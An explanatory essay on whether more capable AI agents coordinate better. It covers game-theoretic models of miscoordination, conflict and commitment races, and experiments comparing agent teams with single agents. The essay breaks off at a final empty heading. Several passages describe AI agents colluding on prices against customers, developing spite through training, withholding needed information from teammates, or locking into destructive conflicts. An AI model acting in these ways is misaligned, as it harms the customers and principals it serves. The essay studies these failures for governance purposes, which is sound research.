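# Do more capable AI agents coordinate better, and can governance frameworks keep pace?

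## What counts as a coordination failure, and what the two claims say

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal set by a person and chooses its own steps. Current agents run on a large language model, a system trained on a very large amount of text to produce text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes how such an agent works in a loop. The agent plans how to make progress, acts through its tools (a browser, a mailbox, an ordering system), observes the result, and plans again. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has no such loop.

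Agents whose actions affect one another form a multi-agent system, whether or not anybody designed them to work together. Suppose a manufacturer has two purchasing agents, one for each of its factories, and both find that cardboard is running low. They might order from different suppliers and lose the bulk discount. Each might order for the whole firm, which then has twice the cardboard it needs. Or both might ask one supplier for a quote, and the supplier's own agent might mistake the two enquiries for a rush of demand and raise the price. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a larger case of the same problem, in which a dozen agents request a licence to the same content at once, the owner's agent raises its price, and the buyers' agents refuse to contract.

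The firm loses because of how these agents' actions combine, even though none of the agents has broken down. A coordination failure, in this sense, is an outcome that is worse for the agents, or for those they serve, than one the agents could have reached together.

For now, most such meetings are accidental. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026 and found that organisations rarely connect agents on purpose. The main exception was coding, where one agent starts several others to do parts of a job. Otherwise, agents could come into contact through shared documents, calendars and code.

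### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a Cooperative AI Foundation report, gives the standard classification. It sorts failures by whether we want the agents to cooperate and how far their goals agree. Miscoordination is a failure among agents that share a goal. Conflict is a failure among agents whose goals differ, in which they obstruct or harm one another. Collusion is unwanted cooperation at the expense of outsiders such as customers. If the agents' goals are completely opposed, as in chess, one side can gain only what the other loses, so cooperation is not possible and its absence is not a failure.

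Two agents share a goal only if they succeed or fail together, as members of a team do. Agents competing for a single prize don't share a goal, even though they want the same thing. The purchasing agents share a goal if they are instructed to cut the firm's total costs. If each is instructed to cut its own factory's costs, any failure between them is a conflict, even though they have the same employer and may be copies of the same program.

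### Two small games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, defines the difference exactly. Each cell in the tables below lists the payoff to the agent choosing the row, then the payoff to the agent choosing the column. The first table shows a pure coordination game, in which the purchasing agents gain only if they pick the same supplier.

| | Southern agent picks supplier A | Southern agent picks supplier B |
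|---|---|---|
| **Northern agent picks supplier A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Northern agent picks supplier B** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Both agents picking A is one, since either would fall from 2 to 0 by switching. Both picking B is another. In a third, each agent picks at random with equal odds, so they match half the time and earn 1 each on average, and neither can improve on that alone. Knowing the equilibria is therefore not enough for an agent to decide what to do. It also needs a message, a convention, or some other reason to expect the other agent to pick A rather than B.

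Hammond and colleagues built a driving version of this problem. They trained one language model on American rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations without this training and in 31 of 40 with it. Each model had learned a good rule for its own country, but the two rules were incompatible.

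Copies of one model have an advantage in such a game because they tend to choose alike. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, describes a run in which 18 of 30 agents gave their separate branches of a software project the same name. This is an example of correlated behaviour, in which agents make the same choice at the same time because they reason alike or react to the same signal. Correlated behaviour helps when agents need to match, but it is a problem when they need to divide up the work.

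The second table is the prisoner's dilemma. Here the agents belong to different firms and book delivery slots with the same haulier. Each can book the one slot it needs, or book every slot and cancel the spare ones later. (Hammond and colleagues have a personal assistant doing this with every restaurant in town.)

| | Firm B's agent books one slot | Firm B's agent books every slot |
|---|---|---|
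| **Firm A's agent books one slot** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Firm A's agent books every slot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B's agent books one slot, A's agent gets 3 by booking everything and 2 by booking one slot. If B's agent books everything, A's agent gets 1 by doing the same and 0 by booking one slot. A's agent therefore does better by booking everything in either case, and the same is true for B's agent. The only equilibrium is for both agents to book everything, which gives each firm 1, although each would get 2 if both agents booked one slot. A situation like this, in which each agent gains by not cooperating although all would be better off if all cooperated, is a social dilemma.

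Better information about the other side does not solve the problem, because an agent that knows its counterpart will hold back has the most to gain from grabbing. As Clifton points out in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, the two agents lack a way to bind themselves to cooperate. A cooperation mechanism is something added to the situation, such as a contract or a mediator, that makes cooperating the better choice for self-interested agents. A cancellation fee would work in this example. If the haulier charges more than 1 to any agent that books everything, each agent does better by holding back, whatever the other does.

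Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome, among agents with partly differing goals, that falls short of the Pareto frontier, meaning that some agent could gain without any other losing. Only the 1, 1 cell meets this definition. The definition excludes the outcome where one agent takes everything and the other gets nothing, because even though the firms together earn 3 instead of 4, no change would help the loser without hurting the winner. Two experiments can therefore disagree simply because one researcher counts how often agents cooperate, and so records that outcome as a failure, while the other counts only outcomes that every agent would trade away.

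Collusion can have the same payoffs. If the agents set prices for two rival shops instead of making bookings for two firms, and "cooperate" means keeping the price high, then customers overpay in the 2, 2 cell. The agents have solved their dilemma, but the table leaves out the customers, who lose by it. Collusion is therefore a different kind of problem from miscoordination and conflict, which are shortages of cooperation. Anything that helps agents reach agreements should reduce those two problems but makes collusion easier.

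### Capability and cooperative disposition

An agent's capability is easy to confuse with its cooperative disposition. Capability is how well the agent performs tasks alone. Researchers measure this in different ways, so each result needs to be reported with the measure used. Cooperative disposition is the agent's tendency to help, share and compromise when it can.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) separates agents' ability to do the work from their willingness to share information. Ten copies of a model each held pieces of information that the others needed. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and every agent was instructed to maximise the whole group's revenue. Groups of OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while groups of the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. When the researchers' software answered every request automatically, so that o3 only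 had to ask for information and submit finished tasks, it reached 95%. This shows that o3 could do the work, and that its groups fell short because agents didn't send each other the information they needed.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger survey, in which 25 models played 38 standard games. Scores in the coordination games were fairly close together, from 0.62 to 0.85. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did. Cooperation still rose with capability among Anthropic's models, from about 40% for the cheaper ones to about 70% for the stronger ones. Defecting is the rational choice for a purely selfish player, so a low cooperation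 rate is not a sign of incompetence.

### The capability claim and its opposite

The capability claim is about what happens to coordination failures as agents get better at their work. It has three versions, which differ in strength and need different evidence.

The weak claim is that capability alone does not remove coordination failures. Anthropic takes this position, concluding from its experiments that coordination does not emerge naturally from stronger intelligence. Failures that persist among strong agents are enough to support this claim, which would remain true even if failures became rarer every year.

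The middle form is that capability changes how agents fail to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues compare advanced AI systems to adults, who may be able to stop children fighting but still have conflicts of their own. Anthropic saw a modest example in shared software projects. Agents running on its older models changed the same files and abandoned much of the conflicting work. Most of the newer models avoided these conflicts, but mainly by hardly working together. The most recent model tested, Sonnet 5, shared files and finished its changes, so the lack of collaboration may also be temporary.

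The strong form of the claim is that capability makes failures more frequent or more severe. Frequency has to be measured per interaction. If ten times as many agents each fail half as often, there will be five times as many failures, but because of wider use, not capability. Severity is a separate quantity, because an agent that rarely gets into conflicts may do more damage when it does.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. But they warn that conflict and collusion may get worse, because in those cases the agents' goals are at odds with the result people want. This forecast is based on incentives and still needs measurements to support it.

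The opposing claim is that capable agents will coordinate far better than people do, and will keep improving. Krier makes the fullest case for it in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, writing that "Better cognitive capabilities also means better coordination". Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. The paper starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people could settle many of their conflicts privately if bargaining were easy. Usually it isn't, because finding everyone affected, agreeing on terms and enforcing the deal all take effort, which economists call transaction costs. Governments therefore step in with blunt general rules. Krier argues that agents could do this work for pennies. In Krier's example, a family with an asthmatic child has an agent that sets a price for diesel lorries entering their street, and a lorry's agent works out at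 once whether to pay it or take another route.

Economists and research funders have taken up the same idea. *The Coasean Singularity?* describes agents "dramatically reducing transaction costs" in digital markets, and Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, writes that AI is already "collapsing" them. An older forum post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, went further and raised the possibility that AIs could merge into a single agent by combining their goals. A later post, *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, called good coordination among AIs a common assumption with little justification, partly because current systems may have no explicit goals to combine.

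The two sides partly agree. Someone who expects failures to become much rarer can still accept the weak form of the capability claim. Krier's agents also rely on institutions as well as their own capability. They have automated escrow, reputation systems, bargaining clubs and courts, and the state remains as "framework guarantor", enforcing contracts and setting limits on what can be bargained over. The two sides disagree about whether more capability would lower, raise or not change the failure rate of agents that have different goals and don't yet have such institutions around them.

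### What it would mean for rules to keep pace

The second question is whether people can rely on governance frameworks or will have to manage crises as they come. A governance framework is a set of rules, duties, standards and technical safeguards that people put in place before a failure occurs. Reactive crisis management means dealing with failures as they happen and writing the rules afterwards. A circuit breaker that halts trading when prices plunge is part of a framework, even though it acts during a crisis, because somebody designed it beforehand. Researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, argued in 2025 for acting early, since adding safeguards to a technology already in wide use is often costly.

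Reid and colleagues ask whether an organisation's governance can "keep pace" with its agents. The phrase can mean at least three things.

Keeping pace can mean bringing rules into force before the agents they address have changed beyond recognition. The SIPRI researchers cited an estimate that the length of software task an agent can complete alone doubles about every seven months. At that rate, the length doubles five times in the three years a law might take to pass, so agents can then handle tasks more than thirty times as long.

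Whether a framework covers all the agents involved is a separate question. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. The manufacturer can give orders to its own two purchasing agents. It can influence the supplier's agent only through a contract or a platform's terms, and it may have no control over an unknown agent on the open web. According to SIPRI, as of 2025 no framework required AI laboratories, or even enabled them, to test how their agents interact with other laboratories' agents.

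The remaining sense is enforcement at machine speed. A failure can spread through a group of agents faster than a person can step in, and a rule that depends on a supervisor's approval stops working once requests arrive faster than the supervisor can review them. Success in one sense does not bring success in the others. For example, an exchange's circuit breaker may act within a fraction of a second but have no force on another exchange, and a voluntary code may be written in a month but bind only the firms that sign it.

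### Which evidence bears on which claim

Game theory can establish whether fully rational agents could still fail, which is the weak form of the capability claim, but not how often real agents will fail. Comparisons of a team with a single agent provide evidence about miscoordination if they are compute-matched, meaning that both sides may use the same declared amount of computation. Otherwise the team may win simply by using more. The most direct evidence on the middle and strong forms comes from experiments and simulations that put stronger and weaker agents in the same situation, whether they share a goal, have different goals or compete for a limited resource. Records of running systems show that failures happen outside the laboratory and what harm they cause, but they can't give a failure rate unless they also count the interactions that went well.

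On the second question, experiments that give agents a contract or a penalty in advance can show whether a rule works when it is in place. Policy documents and their dates help show how quickly rules are written and what they cover. The nearest precedent for enforcement at machine speed is the history of automated financial markets, where regulators have had to deal with programs that trade faster than any person can follow.

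## What game theory predicts when agents become more capable

Game theory models specific abilities, such as bargaining with little effort or expense, reasoning many steps ahead, judging the other side's strength, and making binding promises. It has no single measure of capability, but a more capable agent would probably be better at all of these abilities. Some of them make cooperation easier, some make it harder, and binding promises can do either.

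### Cheaper bargaining

The argument that capability helps coordination starts with Coase. In Krier's example of the lorry and the asthmatic child, suppose driving down the street saves the lorry's owner 5 and the fumes cost the family 8. If the lorry has the right to pass, the family can pay the owner 6 to send it another way, leaving the owner better off by 1 and the family by 2. If the family has the right to clean air, the owner will offer at most 5 for permission and the family will want at least 8, so the lorry goes the other way and nobody pays. The lorry takes the same route in both cases, and the law determines only who bears the cost.

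The deal creates a gain of 3, so it is worth making only if bargaining costs less than 3. Bargaining between AI agents might cost that little.

But the two sides must also agree on a price. Only the family knows that the fumes cost it 8, and only the owner knows that the detour costs 5, so each can gain by misstating its figure, even when communication is easy. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, a survey of bargaining models, cite a result from the 1980s that hidden information of this kind can stop traders from finding a price both would accept.

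### Repeated dealings

Agents that expect to meet again can cooperate without any contract. Suppose the two booking agents from the prisoner's dilemma play repeatedly, and after each round there is another with probability p. Both use a strategy called grim trigger, in which each agent books one slot until the other fails to do so, and then books every slot in every later round.

An agent that keeps cooperating earns 2 a round. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − p), so its expected total is 2/(1 − p). An agent that grabs every slot earns 3 now and 1 in each later round, which comes to 3 + p/(1 − p). Cooperating is at least as good when

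2/(1 − p) ≥ 3 + p/(1 − p).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2p, so p must be at least 1/2. If the chance of another round is 0.9, cooperating is worth 20 and grabbing is worth 12. If the chance is 0.2, cooperating is worth 2.5 and grabbing is worth 3.25.

The threat is credible because, once both agents grab every time, neither gains by stopping alone. In *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham state the general result that players who care enough about the future can keep to, in equilibrium, any combination of choices that gives every player more than a single-round equilibrium does.

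Greater capability could help agents cooperate, since a better agent may notice breaches sooner and remember who committed them. But the folk theorem shows only that cooperation is possible. Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium (*Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, lecture notes). Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, showed that the theory rules out almost no behaviour over any finite stretch of an endless game. Two very capable agents could therefore spend years grabbing every slot without either making a mistake.

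Foresight can even prevent cooperation. If two agents know that they will interact for exactly ten rounds, both will defect in the tenth because neither can be punished afterward. Cooperating in the ninth round then earns no reward in the tenth, so they will defect in the ninth too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they never cooperate. Agents too short-sighted to reason this way might cooperate for most of the ten rounds.

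### Promises that bind

Agents that meet only once need a different remedy, such as the haulier's cancellation fee. The two firms' agents can also create a penalty themselves, by signing a contract before they book. An agent that books every slot must then pay a sum t to an agent that booked only one, and nobody pays if both grab. If the other agent holds back, holding back earns 2 and grabbing earns 3 − t. If the other agent grabs, holding back earns t and grabbing earns 1. Once t is more than 1, holding back is the better choice whatever the other agent does. With a payment of 1.5, the payoffs are:

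| | Firm B's agent books one slot | Firm B's agent books every slot |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A's agent books one slot** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Firm A's agent books every slot** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Both agents have reason to sign the contract because it raises each firm's result from 1 to 2. It works only if someone can check the bookings and enforce the payment.

Very capable agents might not need a court to enforce their agreements. Clifton suggests that they could let their counterparts inspect copies of them, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. An agent whose code others can read could also commit to cooperating if they cooperate too. Clifton cites a 2010 theorem by Kalai and colleagues, which shows that such conditional commitments let agents reach in equilibrium any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone, provided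 they know each other's payoffs and can randomise together.

That theorem gives the optimists good support, but its conditions are demanding. Reading a program's code helps little if the reader can't tell from it what the program will do. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which applies the theory of war to conflict between people and AI, lists the difficulty of interpreting AI systems and measuring their capabilities among the likely causes of failed bargains. An AI agent inspecting another would face the same difficulty. The inspecting agent could run a copy of the other and watch what it does, but this proves little unless the program that later acts is the same one and behaves the same way when the stakes are real.

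### When better reasoning lowers everyone's payoff

The economist Kaushik Basu devised the traveller's dilemma in 1994 and describes it in Scientific American's *The Traveler's Dilemma*. An airline has damaged identical antiques belonging to two travellers, and each names a price without consulting the other. If the prices match, the airline pays both travellers that price. If they differ, the traveller who named the lower price receives that price plus 2, and the other receives the lower price minus 2. Basu allowed any whole number from 2 to 100, but with prices from 2 to 5, a small table can show the whole chain of reasoning.

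| Price both travellers name | Each receives | Best reply by one traveller alone | That traveller then receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A traveller who ignores the other's choice names 5. One who expects the other to name 5 names 4, one who expects 4 names 3, and one who expects 3 names 2. With each further step of reasoning that both travellers take, the payment to each falls, from 5 to 4, then 3, then 2. Yet each has a reason to reason further than the other, because a traveller who names 4 against 5 receives 6, while the other receives 2.

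Players need more than intelligence to reason their way down to 2. As *On Rationality in the Traveler's Dilemma* (2018) explains, each player must be rational, know that the other is rational, know that the other knows this, and so on without end. People who understand the argument often don't follow it. Basu reports an experiment in which 51 members of the Game Theory Society played the version with prices from 2 to 100. Of the 45 who chose a single number, only three chose 2, while 33 chose 95 or more. The player who won the prize had averaged $85 a game. These experts correctly expected their colleagues to name high prices.

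People also undercut more when the reward for it is larger. In one experiment, students could name an amount from 80 to 200 cents. Their average choice was 180 when the bonus and penalty were 5 cents and 120 when they were 80 cents. Over repeated rounds, choices fell towards 80 when the bonus was large but rose towards 200 when it was small. All of this evidence comes from people. Agents that learned their habits from human writing may share the experts' restraint, though agents trained hard to maximise their own score may not.

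An agent that knows it is facing an exact copy of itself has another reason to name 5, since the copy will presumably name the same price. Whether it acts on that reason depends on its decision theory, the rule it uses to evaluate choices. Clifton notes that evidential decision theory, which treats an agent's choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose, recommends cooperating with a sufficiently similar counterpart in the prisoner's dilemma. Causal decision theory, which counts only the effects of the choice, recommends defecting. Two equally intelligent pairs of agents could therefore get different payoffs.

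### Why rational agents might fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states would fight when fighting wastes some of what they could have divided. His model fits any costly dispute, including a lawsuit or a price war.

Suppose two agents have 100 to divide. If they fight, each pays 10 and has an even chance of winning all 100. (Fearon's example uses a cost of 20 each.) Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each agent, so both prefer any split in which each agent gets between 40 and 60 to fighting. These splits form the bargaining range, and its width of 20 equals the two agents' combined costs of fighting.

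Now suppose each agent believes it has a 65% chance of winning. Each expects to get 55 from fighting, so it demands at least that much. The demands add up to 110, and no deal exists. If fighting becomes cheaper, even a slight disagreement can block a deal. With costs of 1 each, the bargaining range runs only from 49 to 51, and the agents will fight if each puts its chance of winning at 52%. Automation that makes disputes cheaper to pursue could therefore make them more common, although each would do less harm.

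Better reasoning ought to correct this kind of mistake, since two opponents can't both have a 65% chance of winning. Fearon argues that rational agents can disagree about the odds only if they have different information. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, prove that even then, under their assumptions, the agents would settle, because each would infer from its opponent's willingness to fight that it had overrated itself or underrated the opponent. One of those assumptions is that war happens only if both sides prefer it to negotiating, but in many disputes one agent can start a fight alone.

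Secrets can also cause fights between agents that agree about the odds. Suppose two agents are dividing 100, and agent A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand without knowing whether a fight would cost agent B 10 or 30. The odds are even, so B would settle for 40 if its cost is 10 and for 20 if its cost is 30. A can demand 60, which B will accept in either case, or 80, which B will accept only if its cost is 30. If B refuses, they fight, and A gets 40 on average. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B's cost is 30, demanding 80 is worth 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 64, so A does better by making the larger demand and accepting a 40% risk of a fight. B can't prevent this by announcing its cost, because B would say 10 whether or not it was true.

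Whether agents can avoid fighting depends largely on what they are hiding. Baliga and Sjöström explain that if only the costs of fighting are secret, a mediator can propose dividing the prize in proportion to each side's strength, and both sides will accept. In the example, an even split gives each agent 50, which is better than fighting, whatever the fight would cost. But if the agents' strength is secret, there may be no procedure that guarantees peace, even if a court can enforce any treaty they sign. A strong agent will settle only for a large share, so a weak one would pretend to be strong unless the claim carried some risk of war. Agents can avoid this problem only by proving how strong they are, and lower bargaining costs don't give them that ability.

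### Fights without secrets

Fearon's other main explanation is that agents may know everything about each other and still be unable to trust a deal, for example when striking first brings an advantage. Suppose an agent wins 65% of the time if it attacks first and 35% of the time if its opponent does. Attacking first is worth 55, so each agent needs at least 55 to keep the peace, and there is only 100 to divide. These are the same figures as in the mutual optimism case, but here neither agent is mistaken. Both would prefer an even split to a fight, but neither can commit to not attacking.

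A shift in power can have the same effect. Say two agents, A and B, divide 100 in each of three rounds, and the winner of a fight takes everything from then on. They are evenly matched in the first round, but A would win 90% of the time from the second round on. If B fights at once, it can expect 0.5 × 300 − 10 = 140. If B waits, it can expect only 0.1 × 200 − 10 = 10 from fighting in the second round, and A will offer it no more than that. Even if A gives B the whole 100 in the first round, B gets only 110 in total. B therefore attacks in the first round, although splitting every round evenly would have given each of them 150.

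A, the rising side, can't make a binding promise to remain generous once it is strong. Smarter agents would see this problem more clearly, but that would not help them solve it. The model suggests that uneven growth in capability may be more dangerous than high capability itself, since an agent whose rival is about to receive a major upgrade is in B's position. One of Fearon's remedies is for the rising side to give up part of its new strength. A way to make promises binding would also work.

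### Races to commit first

An agent that can make binding commitments can use them to make unfair demands as well as fair deals. Kokotajlo (2019) describes this danger in a forum post, *The Commitment Races problem*. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

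The same thing can happen when two agents divide 100 and each would get 40 by fighting. An agent that first binds itself to accept no less than 59 leaves the other a choice between accepting 41 and getting 40 by fighting. Each agent therefore wants to commit before the other does, and before it learns what the other has committed to.

Baliga and Sjöström use a model to show how this race can leave both agents worse off. Two agents hold 50 each. Each can give up a small amount to try to bind itself to a larger demand, and each attempt succeeds with probability q. If only one succeeds, it gets 60 and the other gives way. If both succeed, they fight, and each can expect 40.

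Suppose q = 1/2 and the cost of trying is small enough to ignore. Against an agent that doesn't try, trying is worth 55 on average and not trying is worth 50. Against an agent that does try, the figures are 47.5 and 45. Trying is better in both cases, so both agents try, and each expects 47.5 instead of the 50 it would get if neither tried, which makes the race itself a social dilemma. They fight with probability q², or 25% of the time. If the agents become better at binding themselves and q rises to 0.9, they fight 81% of the time and each expects about 42.

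The booking contract and this race both rely on binding promises but have opposite effects. Both agents know the contract's terms, and each is bound only if the other is, whereas in the race each agent makes its demand alone and without conditions.

Kokotajlo argues that intelligent agents may bind themselves before they are wise enough to do it well, answering the objection that they would foresee the crash and wait. The agents would be better off as a group if they learned more before committing, but each gains by committing early. In his example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies but have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. They meet years later and become locked in a war. Kokotajlo also says the problem may turn out not to be a big one.

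Some replies offer agents a way to resist. Clifton mentions a bargaining rule, proposed by AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, under which agents with different standards of fairness refuse demands they consider unfair just often enough to make them unprofitable. Suppose refusal leaves both sides with nothing and an agent considers 50 out of 100 fair. If the other side demands 60, the agent accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns slightly less than 50 on average, so the other side gains nothing by making it. Some deals still fail, but disagreement about fairness no longer leads to all-out conflict. The rule discourages only opponents that respond to incentives, and an agent that has already bound itself to demand 60 may be unable to lower its demand.

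*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, originally argued that an agent could avoid being pushed around by not simulating its opponent until it had made its own commitment. Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw and narrowed the claim to say that the proposal might still stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from growing into a disaster.

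Whether bargaining is efficient also depends on how many members must agree to a deal. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* analyses groups whose members can announce the smallest share they will accept. An inefficient equilibrium always exists when a deal needs everyone's consent, but every equilibrium is efficient when a majority is enough. A majority can leave out a member that demands too much, so committing to a high minimum gives that member little power.

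### Would very capable agents still fight?

In the forum series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) apply these ideas to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities. They assume that the agents maximise their expected payoffs perfectly. Leaving aside a few implausible cases, they find three reasons why such agents would end up with an outcome they all like less than some alternative. The agents may have private information that they won't or can't disclose, be unable to commit to peace, or fail to settle on the same peaceful outcome, as happens when they make incompatible commitments.

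In the optimistic case examined in the series, agents can prove their strength, so silence looks like weakness. The strongest agents disclose first, then the next strongest, until nearly all have done so. This process fails if the proof would also expose a secret that an opponent could exploit, such as a weak point in the agent's defences. Each agent could then send a copy of itself to inspect the other and report back only what the bargain requires. DiGiovanni and Clifton have shown that an efficient equilibrium always exists for agents that can disclose conditionally in this way and can commit.

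Clifton gives several reasons why agents might fight anyway. They may become able to start a destructive conflict well before they can inspect one another or design trustworthy successors. Becoming transparent may take too long when rivals are catching up. Some facts about an agent, such as how long it would keep fighting, may be discoverable only through simulations that are too computationally demanding to run. Even agents that are better at disclosing information and making commitments may make incompatible ones, because an agent must sometimes commit before it knows what others have done.

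Agents' preferences can also make conflict more likely. An agent that likes to see its rival lose will accept fewer deals to avoid a fight. Clifton warns that training could produce such spite by accident. If developers select the agents that score best relative to their opponents, an agent can succeed by harming the others as well as by doing well itself. Spite is a matter of cooperative disposition, so greater capability would not correct it.

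One reply is that the analysis lists ways conflict could happen without estimating how likely they are. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* similarly says that AI could worsen or ease arms races and destructive competition, and that it is not obvious which effect is larger. For example, better information about who is ahead could make some races pointless. The 2022 series does not settle that question, but it supports the weak form of the capability claim, since even ideal reasoners can fail to reach a deal they would all prefer.

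### What decides the direction of the effect

The outcome depends most on whether agents' ability to prove things about themselves improves faster than their ability to conceal them. If it does, hidden strength stops being an obstacle to agreement, and Coase's argument applies to many more disputes. If concealment improves faster, easier bargaining only lets agents bluff more often.

Commitments help if they are conditional and each side can see the other's before its own takes effect, but they do harm if agents make them alone, early and without conditions. A platform that registers agents' commitments and makes them binding only once all sides have seen them would change the race described above, without making any agent more capable.

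Lasting relationships favour cooperation as long as agents keep a recognisable identity. An agent that can cheat and return under a new name escapes the punishment that the folk theorem relies on. Large first-strike advantages and uneven growth discourage cooperation because they make promises hard to keep when agents most need them.

The effect of capability may also reverse as agents improve. Clifton points out that perfect disclosure and commitment could end some kinds of conflict even though a partial improvement makes them worse, for instance because agents make more threats when their threats are more credible. Comparing a weak model with a somewhat stronger one therefore can't show where the trend will end. According to game theory, the strong form of the capability claim would be true in some situations and false in others.

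## Experiments comparing a team of agents with a single agent

Agents that share a goal can always let one of them do the whole job, so a team that does worse than one agent with the same amount of computation has failed to coordinate, even if no agent obstructed another. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, for instance, the computer scientist Diyi Yang says that paired coding agents lose nearly half their capability.

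These comparisons also test a mild version of the capability claim. If single agents improve faster than teams, better models will make teams less worthwhile without causing conflict among their members. In most of these experiments, though, the researchers decide how the team divides its work, so a poor result may be due to the team's design rather than the agents.

### Teams usually spend more

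Suppose five copies of a model debate a question for three rounds, which takes 15 calls to the model. In the second and third rounds, each agent also reads the other four agents' latest answers, so the team reads 40 answers in all. If an answer makes up a fifth of the text in an ordinary call, this reading adds as much text as 8 more calls. A fair comparison would therefore give a single agent 23 separate attempts at the question.

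According to *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a debate among K agents over T rounds processes as much text as KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r separate answers, where r is the answer's share of the text in one call.

In repeated sampling, researchers put the same question to a single agent many times and take the most common answer. The PACE audit examines nine published studies to see how much this changes the comparison between teams and single agents. The original researchers had reported results for both a single attempt and repeated sampling in 318 comparisons. Teams beat the single attempt in 123 of these, but in 53 of those 123 they did not beat repeated sampling. Only 15 of those 53 advantages over a single attempt had clearly exceeded chance variation.

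One of the nine studies shows how this happens. A single attempt was right 67.0% of the time on average, and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time. But a vote over the five agents' opening answers, which they gave before reading each other's, was right 74.7% of the time, so the debate itself lowered accuracy by about three points.

The team and the single agent don't need exactly equal computation budgets. If a single agent does as well as the team with the same amount of computation or less, the team has no advantage over the best use of one agent. To show that a team does have an advantage over a particular single agent, researchers must give that agent at least as much computation as the team.

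Across the audit, teams scored 5.1 points lower on average than repeated sampling and 1.2 points lower than single agents with a matched resource. These averages don't show how often teams help in general, because six of the nine studies were themselves sceptical audits.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a debate among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 250 exam questions. The debate scored 56.7% and voting with comparable compute scored 58.1%, a difference that chance could easily explain. However, discussion made the copies' errors more correlated. All five gave the same wrong answer on 16.4% of questions after debating, compared with 2.4% when they answered separately.

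### Five ways to organise the same model

The largest controlled comparison is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5, on six benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team:

- **Independent:** three agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs without checking them.
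- **Centralised:** a coordinator assigns work to three agents and checks what they return.
- **Decentralised:** three agents debate with one another.
- **Hybrid:** a coordinator directs the agents, who can also exchange some messages directly.

One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. The researchers used the same prompts and tools throughout and matched the average number of reasoning tokens (the word fragments a model produces as it works). The table gives average success rates and each team's change relative to the single agent.

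| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Change, best team | Change, worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

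The average change over all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%, but the change varied greatly between tasks. In financial analysis, one agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third assessed operations. Crafting a wall in Minecraft, however, requires looking up a recipe, placing the materials and crafting the item, in that order. The centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did necessary work.

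Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the agents' working records, and are not counts of wrong answers. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks, only about 1.2 times the single-agent rate of 53.4%. Centralised teams failed about as often as single agents. The comparison supports having someone check the agents' work, but the benefit is much smaller than the amplification figures suggest.

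### The 45% threshold

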